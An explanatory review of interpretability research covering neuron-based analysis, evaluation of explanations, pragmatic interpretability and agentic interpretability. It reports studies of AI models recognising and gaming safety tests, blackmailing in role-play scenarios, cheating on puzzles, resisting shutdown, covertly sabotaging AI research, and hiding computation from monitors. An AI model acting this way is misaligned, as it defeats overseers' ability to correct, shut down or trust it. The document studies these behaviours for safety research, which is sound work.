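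Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas most earlier research described a neuron by the inputs that activate it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the name "John" more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually meant altering many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

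If this holds up, researchers have a set of discovered units that requires neither labels nor an SAE. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. On that reading, the networks that researchers trained SAEs to untangle were never badly tangled. Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata's at the interpretability company Goodfire support part of this argument in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

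Even if each remaining activation is understandable, there may still be too many for a person to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000.

The neuron findings also leave open whether the residual stream needs a dictionary, because neurons are inside the MLPs, whereas the SAEs in the March 2025 experiment worked on the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably does occur in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Researchers may therefore have needed a dictionary for the residual stream but not for neurons.

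Neurons have the same weakness as SAE latents when used as detectors. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons without using labelled examples and tested how well they recognised harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. When people can name a property and collect good examples of it, a trained classifier will probably detect it better.

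Researchers also use tools other than SAEs to look for concepts nobody has labelled. Kantamneni and Marks both worked on one at Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces an SAE's dictionary of features with ordinary text. One language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning it. Because training does not directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

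## What counts as proof that an explanation works

The concept group judges an explanation by whether it helps people. Someone who has seen the explanation should predict the model's behaviour, or do some other task, better than someone who hasn't.

In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard University and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. At the first and most demanding level, experts use the explanation in real work. At the second, ordinary people use it in a simplified task. At the third, nobody uses it, and researchers instead measure a property they hope tracks usefulness, such as how short the explanation is. The grandmaster study came close to the first level, the test in which 50 people looked at saliency maps was at the second, and measuring the accuracy of an SAE's reconstructions belongs to the third.

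### People and their stand-ins

*Simulatability* is the degree to which an explanation helps somebody predict a model's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study led by Kim for the idea. An explanation can accurately reflect how a model works and still fail this test if nobody can use it.

Human studies are expensive. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy at predicting a model's behavior from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement with a standard statistical test, researchers would need nearly 400 independent answers from people who had seen the explanation and as many from people who hadn't. They would have to repeat this for each kind of explanation they wanted to compare. Researchers usually can't get that many answers from experts. The grandmaster study had only about 50 in each round.

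Some researchers have therefore replaced the people with language models. Poché and colleagues tested how well this works on classifiers for tasks such as predicting a person's profession from a short biography. The language model receives some biographies, along with the classifier's answers and explanations of those answers. It then has to predict the classifier's answers for new biographies, without explanations. The classifier labels half of the new biographies correctly and half incorrectly, so a language model that always names the true profession scores 50%.

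On several datasets, stand-ins correctly predicted over 70% of the classifier's answers after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the classes. With 50 correct answers and 50 mistakes to predict, a stand-in must match at least 20 of the mistakes to score 70%. The stand-ins knew nothing about the classifier, so they were probably making some of the same mistakes themselves.

Explanations added little to this. Poché and colleagues tried lists of concepts, the words that most influenced each guess, and written reasons. Three of the four stand-ins improved slightly, and the fourth did worse. The quality of the explanation often made no difference. In a test with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one method associated "dentist" with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", and even counted them against the class. Another used "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". The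 average score was 71.2% with either method. Explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the stand-in could not easily do the classifier's job itself.

An earlier version of the test replaced the professions with labels such as "Class 1" to block this shortcut, but Poché and colleagues found that this created another shortcut. They wrote a worthless explanation that named the predicted profession as the concept behind the prediction. It beat every real method because it revealed which profession each label stood for.

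They recommend harder tasks, more examples of the classifier's mistakes, and routine comparison with the worthless explanation. Their stand-in models had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might make better use of explanations, but it would also be better at doing the task without them.

People can take the first shortcut too, since anyone who recognises a dentist's biography can guess what a good classifier will answer. A comparison group without explanations keeps this from inflating the result, but when the task is easy, explanations can't improve people's guesses much.

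The concept group itself now relies on stand-ins. In the larger neologism study, language models followed the descriptions of the new words and rated many of the answers.

### Readable latents and unreadable activity

In 2024 the mechanistic team judged its SAEs mainly by sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. Researchers also checked whether a language model could predict a latent's activity from a written description of the latent. This is a simulatability test for a single latent, with a language model in place of a person.

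Researchers usually averaged the scores of randomly chosen latents. Smith and colleagues argued in March 2025 that this can mislead, because it doesn't account for how often each latent is active.

| | Number of latents | Share of tokens on which each is active | Average number active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 990 | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| Unreadable | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Although 99% of the SAE's latents are readable, only 0.99 of the 5.99 latents active on an average token are, or about 17%. Someone trying to explain what the model was doing on that token would be unable to read most of the active latents.

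Smith and colleagues therefore tried weighting each latent's score by how often it is active. This could matter a great deal. In the large JumpReLU SAE, less than 0.06% of latents were active on over 10% of tokens, but 0.06% would be about 79 latents, which together would add at least seven or eight active latents to the average token.

High-frequency latents may reflect something real that nobody has yet understood, even though they score poorly. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most of them come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together. SAEs trained from different random starting points also learn the same overall space of directions, although the individual latents differ. If these latents do reflect something real, the penalty that eliminated them from Gemma Scope 2 could improve a readability score without making the model any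 easier to understand.

Reconstruction error was also hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and that nobody knew what a smaller error would let researchers do. They felt that six months of early SAE research had taught them little about whether SAEs could make activations readable. They learned much more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful requests. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* cites similar evidence from SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, where newer designs did not consistently do better on most practical tasks.

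### The pragmatic vision

Nanda and colleagues made this lesson a general policy. They recommend starting a project from a "North Star", a goal that would help people prepare for AGI, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Researchers can't study future models, so they choose a *proxy task* on a current one, such as suppressing the same behaviour in a model that already shows it. (Doshi-Velez and Kim used "proxy task" for tests without people, but the team's proxy tasks may involve people.) A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

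Projects can also start from curiosity, but the team aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. After two weeks, the researchers look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the deadline once.

In a project the team supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model. The models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered its approach. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued fairly well. They guessed that it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's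 advantage.

The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing. It advises researchers to develop more complicated methods only after these have failed. In its study of why Gemini sometimes resisted shutdown, changing the prompt and reading the model's reasoning were enough.

Finally, the evidence should be about the model's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues would put little weight on evidence that a latent affects the model and appears, from the examples that activate it, to represent awareness of being tested. They would put more on evidence that a steering vector made from prompts about testing makes the model more likely to resort to blackmail.

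Their main example comes from Anthropic, and Nanda (2025) also used it in a talk given at the same time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team made a steering vector for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, although a year earlier the mechanistic team would have expected them to help with such an abstract concept.

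The vector may have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of testing, and so could have caused some of the misaligned actions. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but do not think it happened. They also report that several vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning the tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the measured rate depends on the choice of vector. Sonnet could recognise the tests, which is a good reason to distrust the 0%, but the 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often it would misbehave in real use.

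The Sonnet work also supports only part of the policy, since it is good evidence for simple methods and for testing results on behaviour but much weaker evidence for choosing a proxy task at the start. Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful during research. Nanda and colleagues accept that this works for Lindsey's team, which has good judgement and early access to new models where there is much to discover, but they think most researchers need more structure.

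### Putting the policy into practice on Gemini

In 2026 the team began a series of informal research updates, mostly about Gemini's behaviour and its causes. In the first, Google DeepMind found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse after recognising that a situation was artificial, which complicates the lesson of the Sonnet example.

In one test, Gemini had 15 attempts to guess a number from 1 to 1,024, and the hints were wrong 30% of the time. It often looked up the answer or found another way around the puzzle, even when the instructions told it not to cheat and allowed it to give up. In another test, Gemini played an AI system that learns from company emails that an executive is about to erase it and is having an affair. A third set of tests put ethical rules in conflict with the assigned task, for example by asking Gemini to complete patient records with missing data.

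The researchers used a language model to judge whether Gemini had acted ethically and what it seemed to believe about the situation. Gemini behaved better than its average when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a role. In one run, it recognised an ethics test but still manipulated the data, calling the scenario "an incredibly clever puzzle".

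The update shows a correlation but does not establish that Gemini's beliefs caused its actions. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a model misbehaves in real use at least as much as it does in tests. It also limits what steering can show. If steering exposes misconduct in a model that otherwise behaves perfectly, the misconduct is worth reporting. But if a model behaves badly because it thinks it is in a game, better behaviour after steering is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

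The team next tried to find out where such behaviour comes from. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text (pretraining). They then fine-tune it on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and use reinforcement learning to reward good results. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared the resulting models with the released ones on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, cheating in programming tasks and 50,000 real user prompts. The scores were very similar, which the team had not expected. Most of the safety-related behaviour it measured therefore seems to come from pretraining and SFT, at least in these versions of Gemini.

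Removing the bad examples from the SFT data often does surprisingly little. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an experiment with 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an openly available model. The researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts, using either responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro or the original Olmo responses, which other models had written. The model trained on Gemini's responses often doubted that the year was 2026 and was willing to blackmail, but neither trait persisted when the Olmo responses were used.

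To find out which examples mattered, they singled out the 734 prompts where at least one of the two responses mentioned a date.

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Removed, along with the prompts | Gemini's | Yes |

The 540 prompts that led to role-play also led to blackmail. Replacing Gemini's responses removed the behaviour, but deleting the examples had almost no effect. The replacements showed the model what to do instead, whereas after deletion it used related behaviour learned from the other examples. Google DeepMind concludes that Gemini often blackmails because it tends to role-play. This fits the first update, and the evidence is stronger because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect.

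The team then tried to train good behaviour into Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes two kinds of training material: documents about Gemini's supposed good traits and conversations in which it shows them. The conversations improved behaviour even in tests unlike the training data, including long exchanges in which another model kept increasing the pressure. The documents taught Gemini to name the traits better than the conversations did, but early versions that could name them did not reliably act on them, which a test of what a model can say about its values would not have revealed.

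The conversations also had side effects. When the researchers tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when necessary, it began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Each training example was reasonable, but there were too many of the same kind. In another experiment, they removed examples that began by validating the user's feelings. The share of Gemini's responses with such openings fell from 26% to 20%, but its score on the proxy task, a test about encouraging delusions, hardly changed, so the task didn't measure a real change in the model.

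Tests can find only what somebody has thought to test for. Google DeepMind therefore built a simple agent that looks for differences between two models, which it describes in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*. The agent writes its own prompts, compares the two models' responses and has up to ten rounds to confirm or reject its ideas. It found, for example, that Gemini 3 Flash often named the hero of a short story "Elias Thorne", while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the name. It also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a crisis helpline number when it refused to help with weapons or violence, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm.

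The researchers tested the agent on cases where they knew the answer. It rarely reported a difference between two identical models. When they gave one model a secret instruction, such as to avoid the letter "e" whenever a prompt contained quotation marks, the agent was better at finding the behaviour than at working out what triggered it. It missed the intended difference in a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user was a woman, but it found several others, and those the researchers checked seemed to be real.

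The agent never looks inside either model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) supports starting with such a method. It compares an approach based on a language model with one based on SAEs. The two did about equally well overall but had different strengths, so the simpler method does not make the SAE redundant.

### Detecting deception without reliable labels

All these tests need a way to tell whether the method has given the right answer. This is especially difficult for deception, the problem that first led the mechanistic team to look inside models. Smith introduced a paper in which the team considers detectors that could predict when a model is being strategically deceptive, possibly without any behavioural evidence. Measuring how well a detector works requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the team argues that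 researchers do not yet have such examples.

People could label the harmful requests in the March 2025 experiment by reading them. A false statement is harder to label as deceptive, because the model may be mistaken, confused or playing a role. Whether it is deceptive depends on what the model believes and is trying to do, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal. In the blackmail test, for example, if Gemini thinks everyone involved is fictional, its threatening email may be part of a game. A researcher who labels the email as evidence of a hidden hostile aim could then be training the detector on a mislabelled example.

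Telling a model to lie makes examples of deception easier to label, but following that instruction may have little in common with deceiving people for the model's own purposes. A poor set of examples could also make a deception detector look much better than it is. Nanda and colleagues imagine a detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It would do very well on examples that contain such thoughts but miss subtler deception.

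They suggest looking for lies that occur naturally, such as a model denying that it faked test results. They also think it would be reasonable to postpone research on lie detection until better examples exist. In another post, Smith identifies a more basic problem, which is that nobody has worked out how a description in terms of intentions, such as "the model is deceiving us", relates to a description of the algorithm it runs. More data would not solve this, because researchers would still have to decide which computations count as deception.

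### Objections to the pragmatic approach

The difficulty with deception is a good argument for the more ambitious research that the team has scaled back. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended that research in a personal capacity a few days after the team published its statement. Gao argued that people can debug a system much more easily if they understand its mechanism, particularly when its behaviour fits several explanations. A model that might be scheming is one example.

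A large model contains far more detail than any person could hold in mind, so understanding all of it is probably impossible. A more modest aim would be to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. Researchers would still need to be sure that nothing they left out would change the answer. Experiments can also mislead them when later components compensate for an altered one, as may have happened in the Chinchilla study.

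Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering could succeed. They call it "one bet among several" and say they would welcome even a very complicated method if it worked on an important task. But they are pessimistic, partly because of persistent errors in SAE reconstructions, and accept that, strictly speaking, they have given up on reverse-engineering a whole model. Judging the ambitious programme by its practical results is fair as long as suitable tasks exist. The team doubts that such tasks exist for deception, so a lack of results there would be weak evidence about whether the programme is working.

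Proxy tasks can also lead researchers to optimise for the task and forget the goal. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this danger and advise researchers to keep looking for ways that progress on the task could fail to bring progress on the goal. They criticise even one of their favourite examples, in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to find it. The dataset the colleagues received included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a clever text search could be enough to find the goal. That might not work on a model whose goal had arisen by accident. Barez and colleagues, whose survey treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate research programmes, list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

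The team's advice depends on researchers being willing to reject a proxy even when it makes their method look good. Researchers may also be tempted to reject a proxy because their method failed on it. When the diffing agent missed Gemma's assumption about the user's gender, the researchers blamed the specially trained model, which differed from the original in many other ways. They were probably right, since they confirmed several of those differences. But they had hoped beforehand that this kind of model would be a good test, and if researchers always revise the test after a failure, no failure can count against the method.

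Another objection is that the benefits of basic science are unpredictable. In the discussion below the team's statement, one reader asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had needed to predict the practical effects of their theories before developing them. The reader also thought that pressure to produce results within ten years could discourage the curiosity that leads to important discoveries.

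Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true, and report that their team disagrees about how much basic science to do. They want some researchers to continue with it, but believe that too many in the field already follow their curiosity, because researchers tend to enjoy that work most. They describe the two-week limit as a time to decide whether to continue, and accept that some research needs longer, which answers the charge that they would abandon every difficult problem after two weeks. That answer does not show that the field has the wrong balance, and they admit that they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

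Future AI systems may also differ so much from today's that proxy tasks on current models lead researchers to the wrong conclusions. Nanda and colleagues reply that if AGI arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. If it arrives later, they still expect research with regular feedback to make faster progress. The same uncertainty affects basic research, since a detailed account of one kind of network may not apply to the next.

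### Does a person have to understand anything?

The two groups now agree that interpretability must prove useful by some measure other than its own scores, and neither would accept an accurate reconstruction or a plausible label as sufficient proof. The concept group asked whether grandmasters chose better moves, and the mechanistic team asks whether a method exposes misconduct or changes behaviour.

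The two groups disagree about whether somebody must also understand the model better. Nanda and colleagues count the Sonnet steering as a success even though the researchers had a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening inside the model. They classify it as using the model's internals for control, which is not interpretability in the strict sense. The team used to study a model's internals to explain its behaviour. It now takes on work that either studies internals or explains behaviour, so a probe that detects attacks belongs in its programme even if it explains nothing. The concept group wants both control and understanding, so a steering vector that did not improve people's understanding would achieve only half of the group's aim. That aim is harder to test, especially when the explanation is a conversation that depends on both the person and the model.

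In practice the difference is less sharp. The challenge of finding a model's hidden goal tests whether people can work out something true about the model, which is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted. But the neologism experiments could succeed without anyone learning anything.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), from the mechanistic team, examines a language model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly instead of writing one token at a time. Between revisions, the model passes along lists of numbers that people can't read directly. If people can't interpret these lists, the model can perform a chain of hidden computation up to 28.6 times as long as the corresponding ordinary Gemma model's. The researchers replaced the lists with versions built from only the eight most probable tokens at each position, and the model did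 just as well on tests of its abilities. If people can read those tokens, the ratio falls to 1.1.

Many of the eight tokens were hard to interpret, but keeping only those with a probability above 3% also preserved performance. Most of the tokens kept were guesses at the final text or close to it. The researchers then followed individual examples to see how the model's answers changed, and found that its reasoning was sometimes out of chronological order. They also tested whether a monitor could extract useful information from the model's written reasoning, and it did about as well as with ordinary Gemma. Such a monitor is usually another language model, so even this test of transparency does not require a person to understand the reasoning.

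## Can a model be trusted to help explain itself?

A language model can answer questions about itself, which an image classifier or a chess network cannot. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers use this ability. It calls the field's usual methods *inspective*, because researchers examine or open up a model without its cooperation. In *agentic interpretability*, the model takes an active part and tries to teach the user about itself. Nanda co-wrote the paper, although his team had begun studying models' internals partly because a deceptive model's answers would be unreliable.

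### Explanation as a conversation

Kim and colleagues' definition has three components. The model must assist the user proactively by offering clarifications nobody asked for, suggesting what to explore next and adjusting its approach to the user. The conversation must run over several turns, so that the user can ask questions and clear up misunderstandings. Finally, each side must build a mental model of the other. The model infers what the user knows and finds confusing, and the user learns how the model behaves.

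A mental model is an internal picture of something that helps a person reason about it. A language model's picture of the user can be implicit, as when it takes account of an earlier remark that the user knows nothing about gravitational waves, or explicit, such as an organised record of what the user has understood so far. Without either, the model has to guess what the user needs or cover everything at length.

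Most interpretability researchers treat an explanation as a means to something else, such as finding a bug. Kim and colleagues also value users' understanding of the model for its own sake, because they fear that people will otherwise fall further behind the systems they use.

One of their examples extends the AlphaZero study, in which the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves but could not ask about them. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It might identify that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, introduce a new word for a concept that would help, and write puzzles to teach it. This approach to teaching comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks they can do with guidance but not quite alone. In another example, a model trained on the whole history of a software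 project, including its failed experiments, suggests ideas the developers have overlooked. Both examples are hypothetical, and the proposal includes no experiments.

### Measuring what the user has learned

Kim and colleagues distinguish two aims, improving the model and learning from it. They describe both with a *concept function*:

f : (x, y) ↦ c

Here x is an input to the model, y is an output, and c is the value of some property of either or both. The property may be one that people define, such as whether y is a correct answer to x, or one that depends on the model, such as whether it would refuse x or rate y as a good response.

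When the aim is improvement, the user wants to change the model M into a model M′ for which f(x, M′(x)) is better on average than f(x, M(x)). Suppose a model generates a message telling a developer that it understands a code base poorly and that the documentation should be added to its standing instructions. Let f be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the developer adds the documentation and the model goes from 60 correct answers in 100 to 75, the average rises from 0.60 to 0.75. There must also be a limit on how far M′ may differ from M in other ways, or the developer could switch to a better model.

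Kim and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this only measures whether the model got better. Other methods might improve it more. The developer might also have thought of adding the documentation without advice, so a fair test would need to compare the results with those of developers who worked alone.

When the aim is for the user to learn, the user predicts c for new examples and researchers compare the predictions with the true values. For instance, a model might teach someone that it gives flowery answers higher ratings, and the person would then predict which new answers it will rate highly. If nobody can look up the true value, as with an unfamiliar chess concept, researchers can measure whether the player's chess rating improves.

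Prediction scores can be misleading. If a model refuses one request in ten, someone who always predicts that it will comply scores 90% without having learned anything. Researchers should also measure the behavior being predicted in a fresh conversation. A model that has just said it likes flowery language may rate flowery answers highly because of what it said.

The conversation creates a harder problem, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Researchers can show the same saliency map to 100 people and compare the results. But if one user asks a model for examples and another asks for a general rule, they receive different explanations from the same method. The model may also give quite different answers when the wording of a question changes only slightly. This makes it hard to repeat an experiment or tell which part of the conversation helped.

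Testing whether talking to a model helps people understand it is difficult but possible. Researchers could randomly assign some people to talk to the model and others to read a fixed explanation, then compare how well the two groups predict its behaviour. This would show whether conversation helps on average, but not why. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people for quick, cheap feedback during development, but these models may predict well simply because they resemble the model being explained.

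A conversation is also hard for other people to inspect and criticise together. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end, which the user can check and help revise. People could share this summary, but the model could repeat its mistakes in it.

Those mistakes may be common, because models often cannot accurately explain their own behavior. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers who form perfect sentences but cannot teach the rules of grammar. For example, a model may handle long documents badly but be unable to report the problem. Kim and colleagues recommend joint discovery, in which the user keeps asking what the model would do in particular cases, and the user and the model both revise their explanations. This makes the proposal more plausible, since even a wrong explanation from the model can suggest something worth testing.

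### Conversation for teaching, inspection for high stakes

Kim and colleagues think conversation suits teaching people new knowledge and helping society live with AI systems, but they do not want it to replace inspection. They say inspective methods may be a better fit for high-stakes work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals or monitoring it for harmful behaviour. A conversation covers only what comes up in it, and a deceptive model could steer the user away from what it is hiding. Inspection can also be part of a conversation, as when the model helps the user understand a circuit.

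They argue that now is a good time to develop conversational methods, because most advanced models do not "consistently exhibit severe, overt deceptive behaviors". Anthropic has since published transcripts of models covertly sabotaging AI research they object to, including one in which Gemini 3.1 Pro undermines a training pipeline. Anthropic chose the clearest transcripts it could find, so they are not typical, but they show that users cannot assume a model will cooperate.

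The division of labour is sensible, but somebody has to decide where each case belongs, and a conversation with a model cannot establish that the model is honest enough for conversation to be safe. Teaching can also have high stakes. A doctor who learns a false reason for a system's diagnoses may apply it to patients the system has not assessed.

Inspection also offers less than Kim and colleagues hoped. They describe circuit research as aiming for mechanisms exhaustive and precise enough for people to reliably detect deception. Six months later, Nanda's team said it had given up on fully reverse-engineering a model. Inspection still has the advantage of not needing the model's cooperation, but a partial inspection can miss things, just as a conversation can.

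### Questioning a model while altering it

Kim and colleagues' most ambitious idea combines the two approaches. In "open-model surgery", researchers would talk to a model while changing its internals, for example by switching off connections, strengthening activations or feeding inputs into a known circuit. They would tell the model which component they wanted to understand and encourage it to explain what had changed. Kim and colleagues compare this to awake brain surgery, in which surgeons talk to the patient to find out which areas are critical.

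The researchers think this could help even with a deceptive model, because its story would have to fit evidence from inside its own network, which a questioner could check immediately. They also expect a long, probing conversation to make a false story hard to sustain.

They present this as a hypothetical example and did not test it. The results of such an experiment could be hard to interpret. Suppose researchers strengthen a direction that they believe represents the suspicion that a conversation is a test, and the model becomes more cautious but reports that nothing has changed. The model may be lying. It may also have no access to the change, which would be unsurprising given how little models know about their own workings. Or the researchers may have misunderstood what the direction represents. They would need separate evidence against the last two explanations before treating the mismatch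 as a sign of deception.

The alteration may also damage the model's ability to explain anything. That matters less if researchers watch how the conversation changes without relying on the model's account of why. Similarly, a surgeon who stimulates part of the brain and hears the patient's speech falter learns something about that area, even if the patient can't describe what happened.

A fair test would include both ordinary models and models with hidden goals that the experimenters know. Some investigators would only talk to the models, some would only inspect their internals, and others would do both. If those who did both identified the hidden goals no better than those who only talked to the models, inspecting the internals would have added nothing.

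### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

The best evidence for reading a model's words comes from the mechanistic team, which read a model's written reasoning rather than an explanation meant for a user. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, which could be a sign of self-preservation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sabotaged the mechanism.

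The researchers built a similar test in which Gemini had to run a command repeatedly to receive mathematics problems, then submit all the answers at the end. On the third use, it also received a warning that the next use would shut it down. If it complied by running the command again, it could not submit its answers. The researchers counted Gemini as complying only if it ran the command immediately, so even a brief look at the files counted as a failure, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

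The table shows how often Gemini complied in 1,000 attempts at each version.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Gemini told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Gemini told that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and Gemini will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

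The researchers raised compliance from 84% to 100% by reading Gemini's reasoning and revising the instructions. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. The researchers therefore guessed that it was unclear which instruction took priority. Gemini also sometimes did nothing, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown, so the new instructions told it to keep using the command.

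The same instructions eliminated resistance in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, in 500 attempts with each model. This makes it less likely that the researchers had just found wording that happened to work on Gemini.

Gemini also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It did so in 33% of its failures under the original instructions and 89% of those under the advance instruction. The advance instruction cut failures without this suspicion from about 620 to fewer than 20, but failures with the suspicion fell only from about 310 to 140, so most of the remaining resistance came with doubts about the task. Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the failures, and people checked a sample.

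The model's reasoning alone would have been weak evidence, since a model that wanted to survive might also write about finishing its task. The experiments make the explanation convincing, but they do not rule out a mild preference for survival, as the researchers acknowledge. A model that failed 0.3% of the time would still succeed in all 1,000 attempts about one time in 20.

The result also depends on the wording. Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and when the team tried Palisade's prompts, they worked less well than the team's own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, several of which sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete a task. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers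 put standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

One commenter on the team's study accepted the results but rejected the conclusion. The long-standing worry is that a capable system will resist shutdown even if it has no interest in survival, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. Gemini's reasoning fits this worry well. The commenter argued that the clear instruction overrode this reasoning but did not remove it, and that developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance.

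A member of the team replied that Gemini was following a specific instruction in a specific situation, which is different from having learned a general tendency to preserve itself during training. The commenter saw no real difference, because the general danger would consist of many such situations. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because under either one a clear instruction would end the resistance.

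### Reading DiffusionGemma's drafts

Written reasoning is useful partly because current models need it to solve hard problems. An ordinary language model uses a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through text that people can read. Engels and colleagues measure the hidden part of the computation by its *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of steps, each depending on the one before, that doesn't pass through anything readable.

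DiffusionGemma revises each block of text up to 48 times, passing lists of numbers from one revision to the next. If nobody can read those lists, its longest hidden chain has up to 608,016 steps, 28.6 times as many as the 21,235 in the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the lists are readable, each revision ends at a readable point, and the longest hidden chain has 23,571 steps, 1.1 times as many as in the Gemma 4 model. The 608,016 figure is a worst case, since DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce that figure to about a third.

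There was good reason to hope the lists were readable, because DiffusionGemma makes them by blending the embeddings of possible tokens. Suppose that at one position it gives "cat" a probability of 0.70, "dog" 0.28 and all other tokens a combined 0.02. The list is then 0.70 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.28 times that of "dog", plus a small remainder that could carry hidden information. The researchers' 3% threshold would keep the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" but spread the remaining 0.02 evenly over the other tokens. With this threshold, scores on programming, mathematics and science questions did not fall, so DiffusionGemma apparently did not need the remainder.

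They then used 800 real user prompts to check what the surviving tokens were. Even at the start, more than 85% matched or resembled the final text at the same position or within ten positions of it. This standard is generous because it counts any of the 50 closest tokens to each final token as similar, but the result is still good evidence that the lists mostly contain drafts of the answer.

Someone can read each draft without understanding how the model got from one to the next. In one example, the researchers asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told DiffusionGemma to answer before giving its reasons. It first favoured 9, then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. (The count is 9 only if 400 itself is included.) The answer comes first in the finished text, so a reader could easily conclude that the model had made up the reasons afterwards.

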